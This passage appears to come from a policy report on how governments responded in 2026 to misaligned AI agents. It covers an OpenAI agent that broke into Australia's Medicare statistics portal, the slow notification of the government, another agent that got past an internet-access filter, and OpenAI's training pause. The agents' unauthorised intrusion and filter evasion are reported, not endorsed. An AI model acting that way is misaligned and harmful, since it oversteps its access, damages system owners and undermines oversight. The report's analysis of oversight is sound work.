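The launch came later than OpenAI had expected. The Pentagon may have delayed it in response to the attack, but no official has said so, and government software is often late, so the delay alone is not enough evidence of a safety measure.

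### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases of what a spokesperson described to Information Age as "misaligned model activity". Its security team reviewed what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found activity on several Australian government websites, including the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal.

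Documents that the Australian government gave parliament in November show how the break-in happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

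OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted data or set up lasting access. The government took a long time to learn about the incident:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
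| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI said the delay between discovering the incident and notifying the government was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. No Australian official could have suspended a model over the incident for almost three months, because the government's own systems had not detected it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why those systems had missed it, according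 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In July, before it knew of the break-in, Australia's signals-intelligence agency had published advice on this risk, recommending live monitoring of agents, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt them (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). These measures help an organisation control the agents it runs, but they don't help a government stop someone else's agent from reaching its websites.

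Australia's immediate response was mainly to strengthen its own defences. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. At the end of September the government told every department to review its older computer systems, starting with the most critical (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*). Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

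On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and penalise developers. It will also consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their models, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Federal police had opened no investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

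Australian ministers presented the reporting rules as firmer than they were. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the recommendations include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Under the published recommendation, the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text creates no duty and sets no starting date. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

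No Australian agency appears to have suspended its use of OpenAI's models. The known uses were small and civilian. Startup Daily (2025) reported a one-year, $50,000 contract with the Treasury and a $25,000 contract with the body that advises on grants to the states. The Treasury contract would have expired around the time of the break-in unless it was renewed. In June 2026, a training site for public servants with more than 3,900 users offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Department of Finance, 2026).

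Suspending these uses wouldn't have made the portal safer, because OpenAI was running the agent on its own systems for its own purposes. A suspension might have put pressure on the company, or protected agencies if the same behaviour had appeared in its public products. Australia chose to negotiate and regulate. Marles said the country could not run away from AI if it wanted a say in how the technology developed.

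### OpenAI's own restraint

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed this only hours before news broke that it was pausing the training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing, but Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

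OpenAI stopped that training run. It also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model to get answers. Tool use, which OpenAI said it was defining broadly, covers actions such as searching the web or running code. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

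The wording leaves it unclear whether the pause affected customers. Read literally, a pause on inference with tool use could have disabled functions in products agencies were using. Most press coverage treated it as a pause in the company's own training. There is no public report of OpenAI cutting off a government customer or granting one an exemption. The pause would have affected ChatGPT Mil only if it covered customers and the product ran on one of the most capable models, and neither is known.

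If the pause did reach security work, OpenAI may have needed the government's approval under NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum.

Later in September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of anyone holding back a frontier model over its alignment. But OpenAI was acting on evidence about that particular model, not merely on its inability to prove the model was safe.

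The decision was also easier than a withdrawal would have been, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 and nobody's work stopped. OpenAI had not stopped developing the line, since by December Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The GSA had likewise dropped Grok before agencies could order it through the planned offer. In both cases doubts about a model kept it from new users, which is much less disruptive than taking it away from people who rely on it.

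OpenAI also had more information than its customers. It had the logs of its agents' actions and knew which model had done what. The Pentagon had to rely largely on what the company told it, and Australia had to wait for an email.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed it while the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply-chain risk.

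The published descriptions concern how companies should govern themselves. They don't mention a duty for agencies to suspend a model or a right for agencies to see the auditors' findings. An auditor's report could still be useful to a security agency if the agency made receiving it a condition of buying the model.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Unlike an outside regulator, Clayton can probably see classified evidence about models. But he also leads the intelligence community, which uses the models and would lose capability if he restricted them. No public evidence indicates that the Force has the power to withdraw a model from government use or has tried to do so.

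From October to early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a new suspension of a frontier model in security work because of the model's behavior. The Pentagon finished removing Claude in that period, but under an order it had given in March.

### What secrecy could hide

An agency could withdraw a model from a classified system by revoking its authority to operate, and the change would not have to appear in any public inventory. The NSA's review of Grok became public only because people described it to a newspaper 15 months later. Australia published its review's recommendations but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

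The absence of reports is stronger evidence against large withdrawals than small ones, because large ones are more likely to become public. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees a 20 per cent chance that the Pentagon has withdrawn a model from all its networks over doubtful alignment, and a 90 per cent chance that such a withdrawal would become public. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate from 20 per cent to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 per cent. If the withdrawal involved a single classified office and had only a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

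The high estimated chance of a leak in the first case is reasonable because removing Claude involved so many people that the order to commanders soon reached the press. A similar order against ChatGPT or Grok would be hard to conceal. A single office that stopped using a model to summarize intercepts could keep the decision secret indefinitely.

Secrecy may also hide the incidents that would prompt a withdrawal. The publicly known incidents took place on social media, in a developer's tests or on unclassified websites. No government has announced that it caught a model pursuing unintended goals in its own intelligence or military work. Such incidents may not have happened, or agencies may have missed them or kept them classified. Outsiders therefore know how governments responded to Grok's posts and OpenAI's runaway agents, but have no example of a security agency responding to misalignment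 in a model it was using.
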